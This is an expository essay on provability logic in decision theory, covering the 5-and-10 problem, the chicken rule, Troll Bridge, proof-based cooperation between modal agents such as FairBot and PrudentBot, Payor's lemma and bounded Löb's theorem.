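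*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "provable" with "found by this particular search", and that an agent that looks for one fixed sentence isn't maximising utility. The first objection is fair, because if the search is finite, line 1 holds only for proofs short enough to be found, and the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The second doesn't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which looks for all nine sentences of the given form.

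Making the agent uncertain helps less than it seems to. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still reason the same way about the case where it does. If an agent allows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it take the other action, it would judge that action by what happens to agents with damaged circuits, which is a bad guide to what would happen if it chose the action deliberately.

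Agents that learn have a related problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives the choice between the two bills to an agent that uses a logical inductor, and finds no guarantee that it will learn to take the $10. The agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, so nothing corrects its mistaken beliefs about them. Its designers can force it to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that a random action can have different results from a habitual one. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer would never hire an agent whose policy was to steal. But a single random theft might go unpunished, so the agent would learn from exploration that stealing is profitable.

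### Acting against a proof of one's own inaction

The usual repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing utilities, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately.

If PA is consistent, the agent will never find a proof that it won't take a, so it will never take a because of such a proof. If PA proved that the agent won't take a, the agent would find the proof and take a. The result of the agent's search is provable in PA, so PA would also prove that the agent takes a, and would be inconsistent.

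For the two bills, suppose the agent first checks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and then for a proof that it won't take the $5. If it finds neither, S isn't provable, and the only comparison it can prove is 5 against 10. It then takes the $10. So it takes the $5 only when the first check fails and the second succeeds:

f ↔ (¬□f and □¬f).

| Rank | □f | □¬f | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
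| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | false |

The solution for f is □²⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, which is false in arithmetic, so the agent takes the $10. PA can't prove which bill the agent takes, because f is true at rank 1 and false at every other rank.

Agents of this kind seem to need some version of the rule. Suppose PA proves that an agent does something other than a if it finds a proof that it won't take a. Then PA proves □(the agent doesn't take a) → the agent doesn't take a. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take a, however good a would have been. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* proves that for a class of simple agents that know the order of their own search, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

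The proof-based UDT of Soares and Fallenstein doesn't need a separate check. If PA proved that the agent won't take a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take a, or an action earlier in its search that provably leads to the same outcome. When the agent chooses a because PA proves "if I take a, I get u", it does take a, and since PA is sound, it gets u. A comment in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes nearly the same rule, which is to take the action with the highest provable lower bound on utility.

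This protection works only when the procedure evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask it to evaluate a program that always outputs "Low", where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't output "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the result is worth 3, and the procedure may recommend Med. The correct answer is unclear. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High.

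In the table for the two bills, the agent takes the $5 only at rank 1, where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. So when the agent reasons about taking the $5, it is reasoning about an odd situation in which its own theory proves something false. This causes no problem here, because a $5 bill is worth $5 in that situation too.

### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem, which rests on results by Sam Eisenstat, the payoff depends on whether the agent's theory, PA, is consistent. The agent can stay where it is and get 0, or cross a bridge. Crossing yields 10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent uses the best-outcome-first rule, so it crosses if it proves that crossing yields 10 and otherwise stays.

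Let c be "the agent crosses". Then "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" is c → □⊥, which we call K, and "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is c → ¬□⊥. The following argument takes place inside PA.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □K | assumption |
| 2 | c | assumption |
| 3 | □(c → ¬□⊥) | line 2, because the agent crosses only if it has this proof |
| 4 | □¬c | lines 1 and 3, because K and c → ¬□⊥ together rule out c |
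| 5 | □c | line 3 and D3: PA proves that the agent has its proof, and so that it crosses |
| 6 | □⊥ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | K | lines 2 to 6 derive □⊥ from c |
| 8 | □K → K | lines 1 to 7 |
| 9 | K | Löb's theorem |

So PA proves that the bridge will blow up if the agent crosses. If PA also proved that crossing yields 10, the agent would cross and, by K, PA would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent has no such proof and does not cross.

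The table method confirms this. The agent's rule is c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥). At rank 0 the box is true, so c is true. But □⊥ is also true there, so c → ¬□⊥ is false at rank 0, which makes the box, and therefore c, false at every higher rank. The solution is c ↔ □⊥, so the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the agent doesn't cross, even though the troll would not blow up the bridge.

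The nine-line argument would fail if the agent crossed by default when it found no useful proof. Demski replies that the troll is meant to punish crossing for a bad reason, and that one can redefine "a bad reason" to fit the new program. He adds that it would be worrying anyway if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

### Agents with probabilities

An agent that requires proof can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on PA's consistency, so its decision to stay is understandable. An agent that weighs risks would presumably do better. If it gave the bridge a one-in-a-million probability of being unsafe, crossing would be worth about 9.99998.

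Demski claims such an agent stays too. Suppose it gives probability 1 to every theorem, 0 to every refutable sentence, and something in between to the rest. Its chicken rule makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0, and stay if its probability of staying is 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge. Let K now be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

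1. Suppose K is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of K, so if its probability of crossing is above 0, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed for the sake of expected utility.
3. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. This shows that □K → K, and Löb's theorem gives K.

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. The sizes of the payoffs don't matter. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if an explosion yielded only −0.0001 and the agent had initially given it a probability of 0.0001.

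Demski extends the claim to agents that explore at random, facing a troll that also punishes exploratory crossings. He says that an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then stop for good once it noticed the Löbian proof. This case has less support than the others because he leaves out the derivation. A useful test would use an inductor in which one trader holds 90% of the initial wealth and bets heavily on crossing.

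An agent that learns only from rewards, without logic, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes every attempt to explore. It will cross if it starts out optimistic enough, but optimism makes no difference to the agent that finds the proof.

### Is the reasoning sound?

The case for staying is that crossing implies an explosion even without the circular-looking step. Suppose the agent crosses. It must have proved that crossing yields 10, i.e. c → ¬□⊥. PA also proves that the agent crosses, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. An engineer who knew the program and saw the agent step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. On this view, the agent has reasoned correctly about itself. An agent that rejected all such reasoning would also sometimes stay behind for no reason. If a bridge were safe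 exactly when PA proved it safe, Löb's theorem would show that it was safe, but an agent that refused to use the theorem would not cross.

Those who think the agent has gone wrong distinguish predicting an action from choosing one. The engineer can treat a crossing as evidence that PA is inconsistent. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, and its decision can't make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski compares it to a chess player who sees that exposing the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only weak players expose their queen, that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player's mistake is to treat the move as a sign of incompetence before working out what it leads to. If that is right, "if I cross, the bridge blows up" is a true conditional but the wrong counterfactual, because it misstates what *would* happen if the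 agent crossed.

The argument from the second incompleteness theorem is convincing for the agent that requires proofs. It doesn't apply to the agent that uses probabilities, which can take a calculated risk and cross without proving that the bridge is safe. That agent's certainty of disaster comes entirely from the Löbian argument, and it leads the agent to give up a crossing that would almost certainly have been worth 10. The probabilistic version is therefore better evidence that agents shouldn't use these conditionals to choose actions.

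Casper describes a way to avoid this problem that he credits to Demski. The troll's argument works only if the agent's counterfactual expectations follow from its conditionals, so that what it expects from crossing must match what it can infer from the fact that it crosses. If the two can differ when the agent reasons hypothetically, it can suppose that K is provable and still expect a good outcome from crossing. Step 2 then fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied, and the agent crosses. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this the "easy" way to pass, and counts any theory with a separate notion of counterfactual as a form of causal decision theory, whether that notion is based on physical causes, logical causes or something else.

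A designer still has to specify where the separate counterfactuals come from. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic should fail when we imagine a deterministic program giving an output it doesn't give, and how that failure would affect other programs. They aren't sure that the question has a satisfactory answer. Without one, a designer can't solve the troll problem just by removing the chicken rule, because that would bring back the spurious proofs, which can arise even without a troll.

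## Predicting what agents that read each other's code will do

Troll Bridge has only one agent. Suppose the payoff depends instead on a second program that also searches for proofs. Each program's choice may then depend on a proof about the other's. Löb's theorem led the agent to take the $5 and to stay off the bridge, but here it can help two programs cooperate using only each other's code.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

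In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives typical payoffs for the first player.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

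Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The oldest solution is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues trace it to papers by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee, and to later work by Moshe Tennenholtz, who treated a pair of CliqueBots as an equilibrium. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

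CliqueBot is very narrow, though. It doesn't cooperate with a program that does the same thing but has different formatting (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). The programmer could give it a list of acceptable opponents, but would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

It would be better to look at what the opponent does. A program could simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Levine describes a repair in which each program sometimes acts without simulating, for example by cooperating outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its move. The nested simulations then end after 20 levels on average, and two such programs always cooperate. However, the program also cooperates one time in twenty with an opponent that always defects.

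### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead of simulation. Their FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. (We let the search cover all proofs. A version with a proof budget needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem.) In GL, the rule is

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let f₁ and f₂ be the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate. The two programs may have different source code.

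| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □f₂ → f₁ and □f₁ → f₂ | the two programs' rules |
| 2 | □(f₁ ∧ f₂) → (□f₁ ∧ □f₂) | a proof of both gives a proof of each |
| 3 | □(f₁ ∧ f₂) → (f₁ ∧ f₂) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | f₁ ∧ f₂ | Löb's theorem |

So each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate. The rank method gives the same result. At rank 0 both boxes are true, so both programs cooperate there, which keeps the boxes true at every higher rank.

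The programs needn't use the same theory. If one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA + ¬Con(PA), they still cooperate, although the two theories contradict each other. Both theories contain PA, so if PA proves f₁ ∧ f₂, both searches succeed. PA can verify this, which gives line 3 again.

Barasz and colleagues find one fault with FairBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Such cooperation isn't always decent, as they show with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital but doesn't, so it is formally a CooperateBot. Cooperating with it would mean going out and infecting friends, which hardly anyone would do to repay a virus.

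### PrudentBot and the extra axiom

PrudentBot adds a test of how the opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects. It cooperates with X if two things hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

As in the section on GL, □(¬□⊥ → A) expresses "PA+1 proves A", so the modal formula is

PrudentBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

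What PrudentBot does against FairBot depends on how FairBot treats DefectBot. Let d be "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". DefectBot never cooperates, so d ↔ □⊥. FairBot defects only because its proof search fails. PA can't prove that the search fails without proving its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove that the search fails.

Now let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and let f be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". Then f ↔ □p, and p is true when □f is true and the test succeeds. The last three columns of the table show the result when PrudentBot runs the test in PA instead.

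| Rank | d | Test in PA+1: □(¬□⊥ → ¬d) | p | f | Test in PA: □¬d | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true | false | false | false |

With the test in PA+1, d is still true only at rank 0, which the axiom ¬□⊥ excludes, so the test succeeds at every rank. This leaves p ↔ □f and f ↔ □p, the same equations as for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate. If the test is in PA instead, the truth of d at rank 0 makes □¬d false from rank 1 upwards, and both programs defect.

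When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, it tests how the copy treats DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥ holds, because its first condition requires a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and the test succeeds. The self-play equation then reduces to Henkin's equation, p ↔ □p, so PrudentBot cooperates with itself. If it ran the test in PA, the equation would be p ↔ (□p ∧ □¬□⊥), whose solution is □⊥, and two copies would defect.

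CooperateBot meets the first condition because it always cooperates. The second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), because CooperateBot does not defect against DefectBot. Since ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, p is equivalent to □²⊥.

| PrudentBot's opponent | PrudentBot cooperates ↔ | Ranks 0, 1, 2, 3 | Weakest theory that proves its move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | □⊥ | T, F, F, F | PA+1 |
| FairBot | ⊤ | T, T, T, T | PA |
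| PrudentBot | ⊤ | T, T, T, T | PA |
| CooperateBot | □²⊥ | T, T, F, F | PA+2 |

Every □ⁿ⊥ is false in arithmetic, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. PrudentBot's test could also use a theory stronger than PA+1, and Barasz and colleagues note that this would let it cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

An agent like PrudentBot needs the reference to a third program, DefectBot, or something similar. Suppose an agent's formula mentions only what PA can prove about how the opponent treats it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. "FairBot cooperates with me" and "CooperateBot cooperates with me" are then both theorems, so the formula gives the same result for both opponents, and the agent cooperates with CooperateBot too.

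### Unexploitable, but not the best

Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, because each cooperates only after finding a PA proof that the opponent will cooperate, and what PA proves is true.

The argument requires the proof system to be sound, not just consistent. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but unsound. A FairBot that searched for proofs in this system would cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, even though that opponent defects.

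No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. That opponent is contrived, but Barasz and colleagues also found three obstacles to a best agent among the modal agents, whose choices are given by formulas of GL. FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents.

The first is that other agents can punish an agent for playing well against someone else. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot gets 1.

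An agent's safety also depends on which opponents it faces. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. It always makes the same move as FairBot, and modal agents respond only to moves, so none of them can exploit it. But an ordinary program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact source code and defecting against everything else, including JustBot.

Finally, a modal agent can look only so far. WaitFairBot_K, for a number K, cooperates with X when

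¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K).

The first part of WaitFairBot_K's definition makes it defect at ranks 0 to K, so an opponent that searches in a weak theory finds no proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates. Working through the ranks for a version of FairBot that searches in PA+m, we find that the two agents cooperate with each other exactly when K is less than m. Ordinary FairBot has m = 0, so it doesn't reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K for any K. More generally, Barasz and colleagues state without a full proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough.

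### Checking the results by machine

Since GL is decidable, a computer can work out the outcome of any match between modal agents, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does so. In 2026 A. M. Berns formalised the modal agents in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after checking every step of its proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Berns's formalisation as the closest earlier work, but notes that it uses unbounded provability and so has no proof lengths and no procedure for running the programs. Berns's formalisation can confirm that a FairBot with unlimited time cooperates with its copy, but not that a program with a given limit on its proof search would find the proof.

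Two other Lean projects from the same year, theirs and *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), deal with bounded searches, and each is presented as the first of its kind.

### Payor's lemma

The proof that two FairBots cooperate is short only because it relies on Löb's theorem for most of the argument. James Payor found a lemma that can be used to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem.

**Payor's lemma.** If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

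| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2 applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the lemma's hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1 applied to line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof doesn't use D3, and it introduces no auxiliary sentence like Ψ. (A program that satisfies the hypothesis usually has to refer to itself, so the self-reference hasn't gone away. It has moved from the proof into x.)

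Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, applies the lemma to a group. Let A, B and C be the statements that three agents cooperate, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". The agents may use different theories, as long as each contains PA. Write □_A, □_B and □_C for provability in those theories, and □_E X for "all three theories prove X". Suppose PA proves the following about the agents' programs:

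1. □_A(□_E E → E) → A
2. □_B(□_E E → E) → B
3. □_C(□_E E → E) → C

The formula □_E E → E means that if all three theories prove that everyone cooperates, everyone does. Each agent cooperates if it can prove this about the group. Together the three conditions give

□_E(□_E E → E) → E.

D1 and D2 hold for □_E because they hold for each of the three boxes. Payor's lemma therefore applies with E in place of x, so PA proves E and everyone cooperates.

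A comment on Critch's post gives another proof of the lemma, using models, that is easier to picture. Suppose the hypothesis holds at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so □x is true and x is false at some world v accessible from u. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that x is false at some world accessible from v. This contradicts □x being true at v, which requires x to be true at every world accessible from v. If x is "I cooperate", v is like an agent's picture of an opponent who already assumes that the agent will cooperate, and the proof needs no further layers of agents picturing each other.

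According to Critch, proofs of group cooperation shrink from about 18 lines of logic to about 6. The longer count includes the proof of Löb's theorem. A mathematician who has already proved that theorem can reuse it, and the proof for two FairBots then takes four lines. The saving matters more for a program that has to fit the complete proof into a proof budget.

### How the two hypotheses compare

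Löb's theorem starts from the hypothesis □x → x, and Payor's lemma starts from □(□x → x) → x. These hypotheses are equivalent in GL. Line 2 above gives □x → □(□x → x), and Löb's axiom gives the converse, so we can replace □(□x → x) with □x in Payor's hypothesis to get Löb's.

Without Löb's axiom, Payor's hypothesis still implies Löb's, by line 4, but Löb's no longer implies Payor's. Consider a model with a single world, accessible from itself, where x is false. There □x is also false, so □x → x is true and Löb's hypothesis holds. This makes □(□x → x) true as well, but x is false, so Payor's hypothesis fails. The model's accessibility relation is transitive, so D3 also holds. A logic with all three derivability conditions but no self-referential sentences therefore has Payor's lemma but not Löb's theorem.

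For two agents in PA, the new strategy turns out to be the old one. Let agent a cooperate when it proves "if I provably cooperate, b cooperates", i.e. a ↔ □(□a → b). Another comment on Critch's post shows that a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's rule:

1. a is equivalent to a statement that begins with a box, so D3 gives a → □a, and then a → □□a.
2. If a holds, so do □(□a → b) and □□a. By D2, □b holds.
3. Conversely, b implies □a → b, so □b implies □(□a → b), which is a.

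Step 1 uses D3, so this proof that the agents are safe depends on D3, even though their cooperation doesn't. Under the group strategy, an agent that could prove "there is no proof that everyone cooperates" would cooperate for that reason alone, because the implication □_E E → E is also true when E is not provable. One reader of Critch's post raised this worry. It can't happen in PA, because a proof in PA that some statement is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do.

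Agents that can prove their own consistency lose this protection. Ahrenbach's logics of belief drop D3 and contain ¬B⊥ as a theorem, and Payor's lemma holds in them. Suppose three agents reason this way, with A and B following the group strategy and C always defecting. If they all know this about C, E is equivalent to ⊥. The implication "if we all believe E, then E" becomes "we don't all believe a contradiction", which A and B can prove, so they cooperate and C takes advantage of them. The lemma works in weaker logics than Löb's theorem does, but a strategy built on it may no longer be safe in those logics.

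### Belief, trust and probability

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) calls □x belief, □x → x reliability, and □(□x → x) trust. Löb's theorem then means that trust in x implies belief in x, and Payor's lemma means that if trust in x implies x, then x follows. On this reading, agents that use Löb's theorem bring about a good outcome if they believe in it, while Payor's lemma suggests that they bring it about if they trust in it.

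Demski complains that Löbian cooperation is fragile. If an agent thinks PA and PA+1 are both very probably sound, it shouldn't matter much which one it uses, but the choice can determine whether the agents cooperate. This criticism applies to PrudentBot, whose test fails in PA, and to the contest with WaitFairBot_K. It applies less to FairBot, which cooperates with copies of itself across a wide range of theories.

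He expects Payor's lemma to carry over better to probabilities. The earlier reading of □p as "the agent gives p a probability above 0.9" shows why. D2 fails on that reading, and the proof of Löb's theorem needs D2 in full. Payor's proof uses D2 only at line 2, for an implication that is a theorem. If p → q is a theorem, q is at least as probable as p, so □p → □q still holds. All six lines of the proof therefore remain valid, provided the theory proves that the agent's probabilities behave this way and that every theorem gets a probability above 0.9.

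In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski (2023) conjectured that some version of the lemma works for many approaches to self-referential probability, but called his own theorem "only very limited evidence" for this. Later that year, in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) claimed that a version holds in the logic of Christiano and colleagues, whose reflection schema makes an agent nearly certain of its own probabilities. Kumar concluded that groups could cooperate based on probabilistic guarantees. A note added afterwards describes the framing as somewhat confused, though Kumar stands by some of the core intuitions. LessWrong's page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still lists a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

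Even if the lemma carries over to probabilistic agents, the group strategy isn't safe for them. Let A cooperate when it gives a probability above 0.9 to "if we all give E more than 0.9, then E", and suppose C is certain to defect. A gives E a probability of 0 and, by the reflection schema, is certain that its probability for E is below 0.9. A is therefore certain that the condition in the quoted sentence is false, which makes it certain that the whole sentence is true, so it cooperates with a defector. Demski's comparison includes the underlying observation that one can be confident that one's belief about x is accurate while thinking x very improbable. A probabilistic agent would therefore need a further condition before cooperating, which the lemma doesn't supply.

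### Does the cooperation depend on phrasing?

Whether these programs cooperate doesn't depend on their formatting, their programming language or how formulas are numbered. Barasz and colleagues prove that the result of a match between two modal agents depends only on their modal formulas. They also prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents always act alike. CliqueBot can treat two such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

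The objection is stronger if it is about which action requires the proof. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Both could be described as "do what the other one does", and CupodBot sounds friendlier. But if d is the statement that two CupodBots defect against each other, their rule gives d ↔ □d, so by Löb's theorem they both defect. They get 1 each, whereas two FairBots cooperate and get 2 each.

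When FairBot plays CupodBot, one cooperates and the other defects. Let f be "FairBot cooperates" and c be "CupodBot cooperates". Then f ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬f.

| Rank | □c | f | □¬f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove the same result for versions with equal proof budgets, which had been an open problem. They use a proof system in which swapping the words for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image under this swap must therefore make opposite moves against each other. FairBot is never exploited, so it must be the one that defects.

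The outcome depends on which action the program ties to a proof, and by Löb's theorem the program will take that action whether or not it is a good one. The agent that took the $5 had the same equation as two FairBots. But replacing FairBot with CupodBot changes the program's behavior, not just its wording, and lets others exploit it, so a designer who cares about payoffs has a good reason to prefer FairBot.

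The objection is stronger against the larger claim that the theorem shows rational agents recognising the benefits of cooperation. FairBot's formula doesn't include the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its designer decided in advance that cooperation was the outcome to look for, and the proof search only checks that the other program's designer did the same. A commenter on Critch's post makes a similar complaint about Löbian proofs, saying that the agents ought to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it.

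The gap is easiest to see in games with several acceptable outcomes. Suppose two programs have to meet at one of two equally good places, north or south. A program that goes north if it proves that the other will go north, and otherwise goes south, will meet its copy in the north. The same program with north and south swapped will meet its own copy in the south. When these two programs play each other, they go to different places, by the same calculation as in the last table. Barasz and colleagues found that agents like FairBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem of this kind, and they left open how to solve it.

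## Limiting the length of the proofs

If FairBot's opponent is going to defect, FairBot searches forever for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and never defects itself. A program that has to act must stop searching at some point. If it examines only proofs of at most k symbols, it may miss a longer one. GL can't settle whether it does, because □p means only that p has a proof of some length.

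The proof budget alone can determine the outcome. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) match CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, against DefectBot. With a budget of 10 symbols, CupodBot can't write out any proof about DefectBot, so it cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. With a budget of a billion symbols, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

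Predicting the outcome is harder when two programs search for proofs about each other. DupocBot is a version of FairBot that limits the length of the proofs it considers. DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate with each other if k is large enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies do, around 95% guessed that neither copy would find a proof and both would defect. The usual reasoning is that each copy would have to prove that the other finds a proof about it, and so on, which seems to require an infinitely long proof.

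### Löb's theorem with a budget

□ₖp means "p has a proof of at most k symbols", and lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, roughly the number of binary digits in k. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) works out how much each step of Löb's argument adds to the length of proofs in a proof system S, such as PA with a few conveniences. The steps add length in three ways.

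- *Joining proofs.* If p → q has a proof of length a and p has a proof of length b, then q has a proof of length a + b plus a constant.
- *Checking a proof.* If p has a proof of length k, then □ₖp has a proof of length at most e(k). This is D3 with lengths, and the function e is the cost of checking proofs inside the system.
- *Applying a general theorem to one number.* If S proves "for every k, φ(k)", then φ(k) has a proof whose length is at most a constant plus lg k.

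The third increase in proof length is so small because Critch's system uses binary numerals. PA's usual numerals, with one stroke for each unit, would take k symbols to write the number k. Critch also assumes that S can represent every computable function and that proofs may introduce abbreviations.

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of e(c · lg k), for every constant c. If S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then there is a threshold K such that S proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

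Any computable function can serve as e, both here and in the 2019 journal version. Critch expects e to be linear for practical theorem provers, since checking a step mostly involves comparing strings. In that case, f(k) only has to grow faster than lg k.

Some growth condition is necessary. Without abbreviations, a proof of p(k) has to contain the numeral for k, so it has at least about lg k symbols. If f(k) were smaller than that, no p(k) would have a proof within f(k). The theorem's hypothesis would then be trivially true even for false statements. (The 2022 paper asks only that f(k) exceed some fixed multiple of lg k. That isn't enough for the proof, but the paper only ever uses k and k/2, which are ample.)

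### Where the length goes

The proof follows the thirteen-line proof of Löb's theorem, but the self-referential sentence Ψ(k) now has its own limit on proof length, g(k). This limit must be larger than any multiple of lg k, yet small enough that checking a proof of that length requires far less than f(k). In the table, g, e and f stand for g(k), e(g(k)) and f(k).

| Line | S proves, for all large enough k | Where the length comes from |
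|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ(k) ↔ (□_g Ψ(k) → p(k)) | one fixed proof for all k |
| 2 | line 1, left to right, has a proof of length about lg k | applying line 1 to the number k |
| 3 | □_g Ψ(k) → □_e □_g Ψ(k) | checking a proof of length g |
| 4 | □_g Ψ(k) → □_f p(k) | joining the proofs from lines 2 and 3 to the proof of Ψ(k) |
| 5 | □_f p(k) → p(k) | the theorem's hypothesis |
| 6 | □_g Ψ(k) → p(k) | lines 4 and 5 |
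| 7 | Ψ(k) | line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 8 | □_g Ψ(k) | lines 1 to 7 form one fixed proof, and applying it to k takes about lg k |
| 9 | p(k) | lines 6 and 8 |

Line 4 requires the most length. It describes a proof of p(k) whose length, g + e plus a multiple of lg k, must be at most f. Suppose that f(k) = k, that checking a proof takes ten times its length, and that k is 1,000,000, so lg k is about 20. If g is 1,000, line 4 needs 1,000 + 10,000 symbols plus a multiple of 20, which is far below the limit of 1,000,000. These numbers are only illustrative. The fixed proof in line 8 may well be longer than 1,000 symbols, in which case k has to be larger.

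An agent with a budget also needs a proof of p(k) that is short enough to find. Such a proof exists because S has a single proof that p(k) holds for all large k, and applying that result to a particular k adds only about lg k symbols. If S had only a separate proof for each k, the proof lengths might grow faster than the budget.

### What the theorem settles

Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. S can prove this for every k from the program's code, so the hypothesis holds with f(k) = k. Therefore, two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate for every k above some threshold.

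The same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two copies of CupodBot defect when k is large. When k is tiny, neither program finds a proof and both take their default actions, so two DupocBots defect and two CupodBots cooperate. A larger k therefore helps two DupocBots but harms two CupodBots.

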